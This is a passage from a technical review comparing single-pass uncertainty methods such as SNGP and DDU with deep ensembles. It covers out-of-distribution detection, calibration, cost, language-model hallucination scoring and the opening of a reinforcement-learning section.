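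## Do single-pass methods match deep ensembles on shared benchmarks?

Deep ensembles, the usual standard for judging single-pass methods, measure uncertainty by how much their members disagree. A distance-aware network instead assigns high uncertainty to inputs with few training examples nearby.

The earlier example with two classes, centered at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), shows how much these can differ. Suppose five classifiers each separate the classes with a straight line through (0, 0), and the lines tilt by −10°, −5°, 0°, 5° and 10° from the vertical. All five do about equally well on the training data. The entropy of their averaged prediction rises when they disagree, but also when they all give the two classes similar probabilities. Subtracting the members' average entropy gives the mutual information, which measures only their disagreement. The last column gives the variance of a GP with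 a length scale of 1 and plenty of training data.

| Input | Entropy of the average | Mutual information | GP variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), familiar | 0.003 | 0 | Near zero |
| (0, 0), ambiguous | 0.69 | 0 | Near zero |
| (0, 100), novel | 0.69 | 0.55 | Near its maximum |
| (100, 0), novel | 0 | 0 | Near its maximum |

The ensemble flags (0, 100) because the point lies between the five lines, which have spread apart at that distance. At (100, 0), every member gives the same answer with almost complete confidence.

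Liu and colleagues saw the second kind of failure in trained networks. Their "two ovals" problem has two flat clusters that a straight line can separate, and a third cluster that is left out of the training data. An ensemble of ten 12-layer networks made confident predictions on the third cluster because it lay far from the decision boundary, while SNGP's predictions there were uncertain.

Ensembles do better when the decision boundary has to cross a region without data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five softmax networks on a one-dimensional problem with no training data between −2 and 2. Individual networks could be confident or unsure inside this gap, but they disagreed with one another, so the mutual information was high there and low elsewhere. One can't work out in advance whether a novel photograph is more like (0, 100) or (100, 0).

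### Four papers, one pair of datasets

The most common test is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Four papers report results on it for both SNGP and an ensemble, and the results conflict. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Source | Ensemble size | Ensemble's score | One softmax network | SNGP | Ensemble | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | Highest probability | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | – |
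| van Amersfoort and colleagues | 5 | Entropy | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.967 | DUE, 0.958 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | 5 | Entropy | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.977 | DDU, 0.979 |
| Postels and colleagues | 10 | Mutual information | – | 0.925 | 0.937 | DDU, 0.663 |

SNGP outperforms the ensemble in the first row but does worse in the other three. DDU matches the ensemble in one paper but does much worse in another.

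The choice of score probably explains part of the differences. Ten networks were hardly better than one when the score was highest probability, but five networks improved on one by 0.035 and 0.033 when it was entropy. Ensemble size can't explain the differences, because the ten-member ensembles did worse than the five-member ones.

Suppose the ensemble's averaged prediction gives the top class 60%. The highest probability is the same whether one other class gets the remaining 40% or four classes get 10% each, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. If the members' predictions for a house number are spread over many classes, entropy measures that spread and the highest probability doesn't. This is a guess, and testing it would require scoring the same ensemble with both measures.

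SNGP's results also depend on the score. Liu and colleagues used the mean-field formula and the highest probability, while Mukhoti and colleagues drew random logits and took the entropy of the averaged softmax. Switching to the Dempster–Shafer score required no retraining, and with it SNGP reached about 0.98 in Liu and colleagues' own tests, which matches the best result in the table.

SNGP, DUE and DDU each beat their published single-pass rivals in the paper that introduced them, but in each case the team proposing the method had also trained the rivals. Postels and colleagues are closer to neutral, although some of them had earlier proposed MIR, the reconstruction method, which did not perform best in their comparison.

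But their AUROC of 0.663 could mean either that feature density is fragile or that their version of DDU was poor, and the experiment can't separate the two. They used public code for DUQ, SNGP and DUE but don't list any for DDU. Their CIFAR-10 networks produced 100 features and their DDU model classified 88.4% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with 640 features and 96.0% for Mukhoti and colleagues' Wide ResNet.

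They also chose each method's regularization strength by its loss on held-out familiar images. For DUQ on CIFAR-10, this selected a gradient penalty of zero. The DUQ in their comparison, with an AUROC of 0.843, therefore lacked its intended protection against feature collapse.

Across the four papers, SNGP's AUROC varies by 0.035 and the ensemble's by 0.040, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between a single-pass method and an ensemble in any one paper is weak evidence that either is better.

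### Novel images that resemble familiar ones

Neither single-pass methods nor deep ensembles are consistently better on near-OOD images. Of the six comparisons below, ensembles are slightly ahead in three, DDU is about level with them in the two that use Tiny ImageNet, and SNGP is well ahead in one. For the results from Mukhoti and colleagues, the table lists the higher of the ensemble's entropy and mutual-information AUROCs.

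| Training data and OOD data | Source | Single-pass method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Liu and colleagues | SNGP, 0.902 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Liu and colleagues | SNGP, 0.798 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU, 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU, 0.911 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Mukhoti and colleagues | DDU, 0.831 | 0.830 |
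| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Postels and colleagues | SNGP, 0.861 | 0.758 |

The ensembles' small leads plausibly come from novel images that lie close to both the training data and a decision boundary. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100, for example, has features somewhere between those of CIFAR-10's trucks and automobiles. Its distance from the training data does little to identify it as novel, but ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary.

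The ensemble's poor result in the last row is harder to explain. Postels and colleagues scored it by mutual information, but that can't be the only reason, since Mukhoti and colleagues' ensemble reached 0.913 using mutual information too.

One single-pass method, IsoMax+, beat Liu and colleagues' ensemble at detecting CIFAR-100 images as novel after training on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.918. It trains the network to place each image near a prototype of its class. But its probabilities were far too low, with a calibration error of 0.525, and when trained on CIFAR-100 it detected novel images less well than a plain softmax network.

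Results on ImageNet are more favorable to feature density. Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with three-member ensembles at detecting ImageNet-O:

| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

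DDU outperforms deep ensembles with both residual networks but does worse than them with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This fits the argument that density-based uncertainty requires a feature extractor that keeps different inputs apart.

None of these scores would be much use in practice, though. ImageNet-O contains images chosen because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to ImageNet classes, which puts scores based on softmax confidence at a disadvantage. The ensemble also had only three members. The results are no more stable across papers than those for CIFAR-10. Kotelevskii and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.741 for DDU on ImageNet-O.

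### Detecting damage and detecting mistakes

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well each uncertainty score separated damaged images from clean ones, and DDU did better than the other single-pass methods. Postels and colleagues used the same damaged images to measure how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones.

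They repeated the test on CIFAR-100-C and on two collections of street scenes, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. Cityscapes-C applies the same kinds of damage to photographs of real streets. CARLA-C comes from a driving simulator. The networks were trained on midday scenes from four simulated towns, then tested on scenes in which the sun sank from overhead to below the horizon or the rain grew heavier. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout averages several passes with dropout.

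| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP comes closest to the ensemble. It beats softmax entropy on the first three datasets but is slightly behind it on CARLA-C, the driving-simulator dataset, although Postels and colleagues write that it beats softmax entropy consistently. DDU is well below softmax entropy on every dataset, and on CARLA-C it is worse than chance.

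A method can outperform another at detecting degraded inputs and still do worse at detecting misclassifications. Suppose a network misclassifies 5 of 100 clear photographs and 20 of 100 foggy ones, and its uncertainty score depends only on whether a photograph is foggy, so the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. The AUROC is 1 for separating foggy photographs from clear ones, but 0.67 for separating wrong answers from right ones. The score ranks the 20 foggy mistakes above the 95 correct answers on clear photographs, but it also ranks the 80 correct answers on foggy photographs above the 5 mistakes on clear ones.

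The contrastive method DCU illustrates this more clearly than DDU, which also did badly at OOD detection in Postels and colleagues' comparison. DCU had the highest AUROC in that comparison for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.992, compared with 0.937 for the ensemble. At detecting errors on CIFAR-10-C, it scored 0.794, barely above softmax entropy and well below the ensemble's 0.850. Like DDU, DCU bases its uncertainty estimate on the density of an input's features.

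Postels and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. First, density methods ignore the network's prediction. SNGP's score uses the logits, so it responds to ambiguity as well as distance. Second, density methods treat the network's weights as fixed and so leave out uncertainty about them. This second reason can't explain why softmax entropy ranked errors better than DDU did, because a single softmax network also has fixed weights.

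An uncertainty score that ignores the prediction should do no worse than chance, so an AUROC below 0.5 needs another explanation. In the darkest simulated scenes, the networks tended to label the whole sky as "building". If the features of the dark sky fell among those of real buildings, their density would have been high even though the label was wrong. That would be feature collapse, but Postels and colleagues didn't check where the features lay.

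In fairness to DDU, Postels and colleagues tested its density alone, and Mukhoti and colleagues meant softmax entropy to handle the ambiguous inputs.

### Calibration on damaged photographs

Liu and colleagues also measured how well confidence matched accuracy on damaged photographs, with ensembles of ten:

| Test set | ECE, softmax | ECE, SNGP | ECE, ensemble | Accuracy, SNGP | Accuracy, ensemble |
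|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 41.1% | 44.9% |

SNGP is much better calibrated than the ensemble on CIFAR-100-C and about as well calibrated on the other two collections, but the ensemble is more accurate on all three. Log loss, which depends on both calibration and accuracy, is lower (better) for SNGP on the corrupted CIFAR images. On ImageNet-C, it is lower for the ensemble (2.82, compared with 3.03 for SNGP).

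Some of SNGP's advantage over the softmax may come from tuning its kernel amplitude on held-out data, which works much like temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that, after temperature scaling, ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.0085 for the softmax network, 0.0076 for the five-member ensemble and 0.018 for SNGP. They did not report the same comparison on corrupted images, where a temperature chosen on clean ones may no longer fit.

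### Benchmarks since 2024

Later benchmarks compare more methods under the same conditions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* evaluated Bayesian, evidential and deterministic methods on ImageNet in 2024, using models that are now two years old, and found that none produced separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in practice.

Gillis and Trappenberg's July 2026 survey still ranks deep ensembles first for overall uncertainty quality, and puts DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for OOD detection with little compute. These ratings are qualitative and based on the literature, so they are subject to the disagreements described above. DUQ's rating seems too high, given that two groups could not train it on CIFAR-100.

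The *probly* benchmark, from late 2026, trained its methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and used ensembles of ten. For far-OOD images (photographs of textures and of plants and animals), deep ensembles and credal relative likelihood both clearly outperformed a single softmax network. Credal relative likelihood also trains several networks, but it stops some of them early and treats the spread of their predictions as a range of plausible probabilities. Posterior Networks were among the worst methods on these images. When the task was to reject likely mistakes, the single softmax network was hard to beat, and Posterior Networks did consistently worse.

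The failure of Posterior Networks doesn't necessarily mean that DDU or SNGP would fail too. In the benchmark's ImageNet experiments, the normalizing flows in Posterior Networks received only 16 features, whereas DDU uses an ordinary classifier's full feature vector.

Single-pass methods do better in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues also ran their active-learning experiment with ordinary digits only, adding five labels at a time. A softmax network needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and DDU needed 160. An ensemble of three networks needed 185 labels using entropy to select examples and 155 using mutual information. DDU therefore needed only five more labels than the better ensemble while training a third as many networks.

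*probly* ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labeled images and adding more over nine rounds. The ensembles did best, but DUQ and a method that learns a probability distribution over the output layer's weights each came close with a single network. Ensembles trained on randomly chosen images already matched a single network that picked the images on which it scored its top two classes most closely, so much of the ensembles' lead did not come from choosing images well. The ranking also depended on the data, and on two collections of tabular data, most of the uncertainty methods did no better than choosing at random.

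### What each method costs

The reason to prefer one network over ten is cost, and here too the measurements vary. Postels and colleagues timed each method per CIFAR-10 image, using a ResNet-50 on one graphics processor:

| Method | Training (ms) | Prediction (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 1.13 | 5.17 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 |
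| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 |

An ensemble was not timed, but five softmax networks run one after another would take about 5.7 milliseconds per image to train and 1.8 to make a prediction. By these figures, SNGP saves about three quarters of the ensemble's prediction time and a little over half of its training time. It saves less in training because it takes more than twice as long to train as a single softmax network.

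Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP and DUE took almost no longer to run than the softmax network, while DUQ took 3.5 times as long and a five-member ensemble took five times as long. Their code, hardware and networks were different, and the time spectral normalization takes depends heavily on the implementation.

In the *probly* benchmark, training an ensemble of ten took about 25 hours on ImageNet, compared with 3 hours for a single model, and 5 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with half an hour. The members of an ensemble can train and run in parallel, so with enough processors an ensemble can give an answer almost as quickly as one network. Parallelism doesn't reduce the total computation or memory, which matters most on a phone or in a car.

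### Ensembles of SNGP networks

Since ensembles and distance-aware layers respond to different things, they can also be combined. Liu and colleagues trained ten SNGP networks and averaged their predictions:

| Test | Ordinary ensemble | One SNGP | Ten SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.967 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.920 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
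| AUROC, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.819 |
| AUROC, out-of-scope chatbot requests | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.973 |
| AUROC, new bacteria | 0.671 | 0.672 | 0.687 |
| ECE, CIFAR-10-C | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
| ECE, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.039 |

An ensemble of SNGP networks beats both a single SNGP network and an ordinary deep ensemble on most measures. Liu and colleagues recommend it when there is enough computing power, and they write that ensembling improves every metric on the CIFAR datasets. But their results contain exceptions, such as CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where one SNGP network did slightly better than ten, though by less than the variation between runs.

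The calibration error on ImageNet is a clearer exception, probably because the averaged networks were already well calibrated. The highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so averaging never raises mean confidence. But it does raise accuracy, here from 76.1% to 78.1%. If each SNGP network's confidence matched its accuracy, the ensemble would be underconfident by at least two percentage points. Averaging helps on damaged photographs, probably because the individual networks are overconfident there. Temperature scaling on the averaged prediction would be a simple way to correct the ImageNet result.

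Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the GP layer, since ten networks with that layer but no spectral normalization detected novel images just as well as ten full SNGP networks.

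## Do distance-based scores work on the features of large pretrained models?

Most of the networks compared so far learned their features from the same small collection of images that defined what was familiar. A pretrained model first learns features from a very broad collection of text or images, and fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task.

Pretraining should reduce feature collapse. In the two-feature problem, keeping x₂ doesn't lower the training loss of a network trained only on the sign of x₁. If the network had first been trained on many other tasks, some of which depended on x₂, its features would probably preserve x₂, at least until fine-tuning removed it.

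But pretraining makes it less clear what "the training data" means. Suppose a company pretrains a model on web text and then fine-tunes it on BBC news articles. A chat transcript would be novel compared with the articles but not with the web text.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to measure distances from the pretraining data. The data are enormous and usually unpublished, and a model may do badly on parts of them, so being close to them doesn't guarantee that the model handles an input well. Researchers therefore usually measure distances from task data. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) fits its distance scores on a held-out part of the training data and uses a broad text corpus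 only as a background for comparison.

### SNGP on BERT

BERT-base is a language model with about 110 million parameters that Google pretrained in 2018. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on CLINC, the collection of chatbot requests, and tested whether it could detect 1,500 requests that fit none of CLINC's 150 services. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | AUROC, out-of-scope requests | Calibration error | Accuracy |
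|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.897 | 0.024 | 96.5% |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 | 0.037 | 95.4% |
| GP layer only | 0.941 | 0.075 | 95.9% |
| SNGP (both) | 0.969 | 0.014 | 96.6% |
| MC dropout | 0.938 | 0.021 | 96.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 | 0.013 | 97.5% |

SNGP is much better at detection than the plain network. It beats the ensemble by only 0.005, and the results for each varied by about 0.01, so these two are about equally good at detection, though the ensemble is more accurate.

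Spectral normalization raised the AUROC even with an ordinary output layer. Calibration got worse with either spectral normalization or the GP layer alone, but improved with both. The argument that spectral normalization keeps different inputs apart doesn't cover BERT's attention layers, so it can't explain these gains.

### Why attention breaks the distance guarantee

Language models represent text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the whole sequence:

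output at position i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ V xⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp((Q xᵢ)·(K xⱼ))

Q, K and V are weight matrices, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 at each position. (Attention also divides the dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, which is 1 in the example below.)

In an ordinary layer, the largest singular value of the weight matrix limits how far the output can move when the input changes. Attention multiplies one part of the input by another, so even if the singular values of the Q, K and V weight matrices are limited, a small change in one token can change the output greatly when the other tokens are large.

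Suppose each token is a single number, Q and K are 0.9, and V is −0.9. Spectral normalization with a limit of 0.9 would leave all three unchanged. The sequences (0, 10, −10) and (9, 10, −10) are 9 apart.

In the first sequence, the first token is 0, so all its dot products are 0 and it gives equal weight to the three tokens, whose average is 0. In the second sequence, the first token is 9 and gives almost all its weight to the 10. The layer's output there is about −9, which cancels the 9 carried by the skip connection. After the skip connection, the sequences are (0, 1, −1) and roughly (0.0006, 1.0003, −1).

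The two sequences are now less than 0.001 apart. If the branch had a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the residual bound would keep them at least 0.9 apart. So a skip connection and a strict limit on every weight matrix don't prevent feature collapse in a transformer, the type of network that most language models use.

Real transformers limit the size of the vectors with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. That makes the extreme case above less likely, but it also turns (1, −1) and (10, −10) into the same vector. BERT applies layer normalization after the skip connection, so the skip connection can't preserve the difference between them.

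### Plex and larger pretrained models

Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plex*, tested a GP output layer on larger models. They used versions of the language model T5 with up to 880 million parameters. They also used vision transformers with up to 325 million parameters, which they had pretrained on up to 4 billion images. Their listed components include BatchEnsemble, an efficient form of ensemble whose members share most of their weights, but not spectral normalization.

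They added the GP layer only during fine-tuning, so its variance depends on the fine-tuning data. On ImageNet, using it during pretraining as well made little difference. Anyone with a pretrained model can add the layer later.

For T5, Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 54 measures of accuracy, calibration and robustness. BatchEnsemble with a GP layer and BatchEnsemble alone performed best overall. Both outperformed a deep ensemble at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at identifying what a chatbot user wants, and the version with the GP layer was slightly better. MC dropout did best at detecting toxic comments.

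The GP layer itself therefore seems to contribute little. For images, the best combination replaced it with a layer that models label noise (aleatoric uncertainty).

The quality of the pretrained features may matter more than the output layer. Across the models, the AUROC for detecting images of new classes correlated at 0.99 with performance on the pretraining data. That detection score was the highest softmax probability, so the result doesn't show how well distances would have worked. In a separate demonstration, Tran and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained features, with no fine-tuning, to separate ImageNet photographs from photographs of places.

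### Detecting unfamiliar articles

A summarizer has no fixed list of classes, so it has no class centers to measure distance from. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, instead fitted one Gaussian to all the training inputs and another to all the training outputs. They used PEGASUS, a pretrained summarizer they had fine-tuned on BBC news articles.

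They averaged the final-layer vectors of each document's tokens to get one vector per document. They computed its squared Mahalanobis distance from 10,000 BBC examples and subtracted its squared distance from 10,000 general web pages. An article with a squared distance of 40 from the BBC examples and 30 from the web pages scores 10, which suggests it is novel for this task. If the squared distances were 40 and 45, it would score −5 and count as familiar.

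The usual alternative is perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating other sources from BBC articles.

| Test source | Input distance | Relative input distance | Relative output distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.424 |
| 38 news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.665 |
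| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.851 |

The distances are much better than perplexity, which is worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The model tended to be more confident about those articles than about BBC articles, even though one of its common failures was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

Subtracting the background distance helped most with articles from other news publishers. Some of this success may come from superficial cues, since a chat dialogue has a different layout from a news article.

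Ren and colleagues also trained an English–French translation model from scratch. Relative input distance detected text about information technology with an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.343 for perplexity. But it scored only 0.389 on legal text. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal text also appeared in the training data, a larger share than for any other test set.

### A familiar article can still get a bad summary

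Detecting an unfamiliar article is useful only if it helps predict whether the summary will be bad. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score predicted the ratings. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
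|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Separate fact-checking model | 0.337 | 0.381 |

On BBC articles, distance has almost no relation to summary quality. It predicts quality well across all four sources together because PEGASUS writes worse summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text, and distance identifies such text. Similarly, on damaged photographs, feature density could detect the damage but was poor at detecting mistakes.

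Adding the distance and perplexity rankings keeps most of perplexity's value on familiar articles and does better than either score alone on the full set. Distance did less well in translation. Across all the test sets, relative input distance had a τ of 0.195 and perplexity had 0.286, while adding their ranks gave 0.361.

### Why a generated answer is harder to score than a label

A classifier outputs one label from a fixed list, which is either right or wrong, whereas a generated answer may contain hundreds of tokens, any one of which can make it wrong. There are also many correct ways to phrase an answer, so an unusual one isn't necessarily a mistake. Because the model generates each token from the ones before it, an early error can lead to others.

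Averaging the token vectors makes a single wrong token hard to detect. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and 19 of them are at the center of the reference data. The other token is a wrong date, at a distance of 10 from the center. The average vector is only 0.5 from the center, which gives a squared distance of 0.25. Averaging the tokens' squared distances instead gives 100/20 = 5.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested both approaches on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They ranked answers by uncertainty and measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers rose as they rejected the most uncertain ones. They scaled this measure so that a random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1.

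Distances between whole-answer averages scored close to zero or below on most datasets. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but even there they did no better than the probability of the answer. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except a set of dialogue summaries, where the methods were about equal. The middle layers usually worked best.

### Measuring distance from correct answers

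Vazhentsev and colleagues also changed the reference set. They had each model answer questions from a training set, kept the tokens from answers that were correct or good enough, and measured distances from those tokens. On questions about medicine and common misconceptions, this raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with using all the answers.

The distance therefore now measures more than how novel an input is. A token can be far from the reference set because the topic is unfamiliar or because the model tends to produce similar tokens when it is wrong.

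The full method computes the average distance at each layer and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from these distances. One version also uses the probability of the whole answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy, shown in the last column, generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Questions | Answer probability | Distances | Distances and probability | Semantic entropy |
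|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.669 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.171 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.424 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.220 |

The distances alone beat answer probability on only two of the five datasets. Combining them with probability works best on four, and the gain on MMLU is very large. Some of that gain may come from training on examples of right and wrong answers, which the probability score doesn't use. Factoscope, another method that trains on the model's internal states, scored 0.727 on MMLU but did poorly on most other datasets.

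The method adds 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers add 315% to 700%. However, it needs access to the model's internal features, so people who can see only a model's text can't use it.

The regression also doesn't always carry over to new tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on other datasets, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, well below the 0.277 for answer probability, which needs no training. On MMLU it fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still far better than probability. Combining the two scores by their rankings instead held up better, reaching 0.283 on TruthfulQA.

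So distance-based scores, which are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, can become unreliable when the task is unfamiliar. The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026 have.

### Is the last layer enough?

SNGP and the GP layer in Plex treat the output weights as uncertain and everything before them as fixed. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested what this leaves out. (This is not the Wilson who helped develop deep kernel learning.)

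They approximated a trained network with a function that is linear in its weights, using the slope of the output with respect to each weight. They then treated either all the weights or only the last layer's weights as uncertain, and compared the resulting uncertainties.

The only language model they tested was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.842 with all the weights and 0.823 with the last layer, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours and used 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71.

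The two versions also performed about equally well on image classification with ResNet-50 and on nine regression datasets. Deep ensembles still performed best on the image tasks where Wilson and colleagues had enough computing power to run them.

Their theory covers very large networks with random weights. In one case, when there are many more training examples than last-layer features, the last layer gives a worse fit. This is common in practice. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer features, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. In their experiments, though, the disadvantage disappeared once the networks were trained.

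Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. The strong results of deep ensembles count against this conclusion because the ensemble members learn different features. The two-feature problem also counts against it.

Write that network as v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where training has set v and w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0. The slope with respect to v, the last-layer weight, is x₁. The slopes with respect to w₁ and w₂ are x₁ and x₂. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1. The resulting variances are approximately:

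| Input | Last layer uncertain | All weights uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| (1, 1000), novel | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The last-layer version gives both inputs the same variance because they have the same feature. The full version includes the remaining uncertainty about w₂, which x₂ = 1,000 magnifies. So the last layer is enough only if its features distinguish the inputs that matter. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't test this, because it measured errors on ordinary film reviews and included no OOD text.

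### Does ensemble disagreement shrink in larger models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that ensembles may also have a problem at large scale, because their members may disagree too little. If the predictions of single networks have variance v, averages of M networks have variance v/M. Several large ensembles would therefore agree almost completely, even on inputs where the networks within each ensemble disagree. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

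To demonstrate the first part, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one network to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs fell modestly. Part of the drop in disagreement came from having fewer groups rather than from averaging within them, because a variance estimated from two groups is on average half the true value, while one estimated from 24 groups is almost all of it. But disagreement also shrank in a small regression problem where the number of groups stayed at ten.

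The evidence on wide networks is mixed. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made their layers up to 64 times wider. Accuracy stayed about the same, and disagreement within the ensembles fell on both digits and pictures of clothing. Yet the AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly.

That is possible because AUROC depends only on the ranking. A fixed threshold is less reliable. For example, if disagreement on clothing falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 chosen for the small networks no longer flags any of it. Kirsch also cites a study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 did become much worse at detecting OOD inputs.

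In another experiment, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. The extracted networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width, which fits the idea of a hidden ensemble. But the entropy of the extracted networks' averaged prediction detected clothing less well than the wide network's own softmax entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that these results don't prove the explanation, and the experiments include no language models.

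Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with the same features, which is another reason to expect them to disagree less. On ImageNet, Tran and colleagues found that deep ensembles did better when each member was also pretrained separately. But pretraining is usually the stage that takes the most computation, and repeating it ten times is rarely practical for a large model. Tran and colleagues also found that one larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that used about the same amount of computation.

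## What happens when these methods are used in reinforcement learning and control?

A robot's actions determine what it sees next, so its mistakes affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In imitation learning, it copies an expert's recorded demonstrations. In both, one bad action can put the agent in a situation its training data don't cover, where its next action is likely to be worse. If each step has a 1% chance of this, the chance of it happening at least once in 200 steps is about 87%.

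The training targets can also move. Many RL agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They train it toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The target therefore contains the network's own estimate. Suppose γ is 0.99, r is 0, and the agent passes through a state 500 times while its estimate for the next state is 0. If it then discovers that the next state is worth 10, the target for the first state jumps to 9.9. A distance-based score would have rated the first state as thoroughly familiar even while its value was wrong.

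Training on reward or imitation also doesn't require the network to keep information that didn't affect past returns or the expert's choices. If a robot's motor never overheated in training, the network may discard the temperature reading and map a hot motor to the same features as a cool one.

### Value learning in simple simulations

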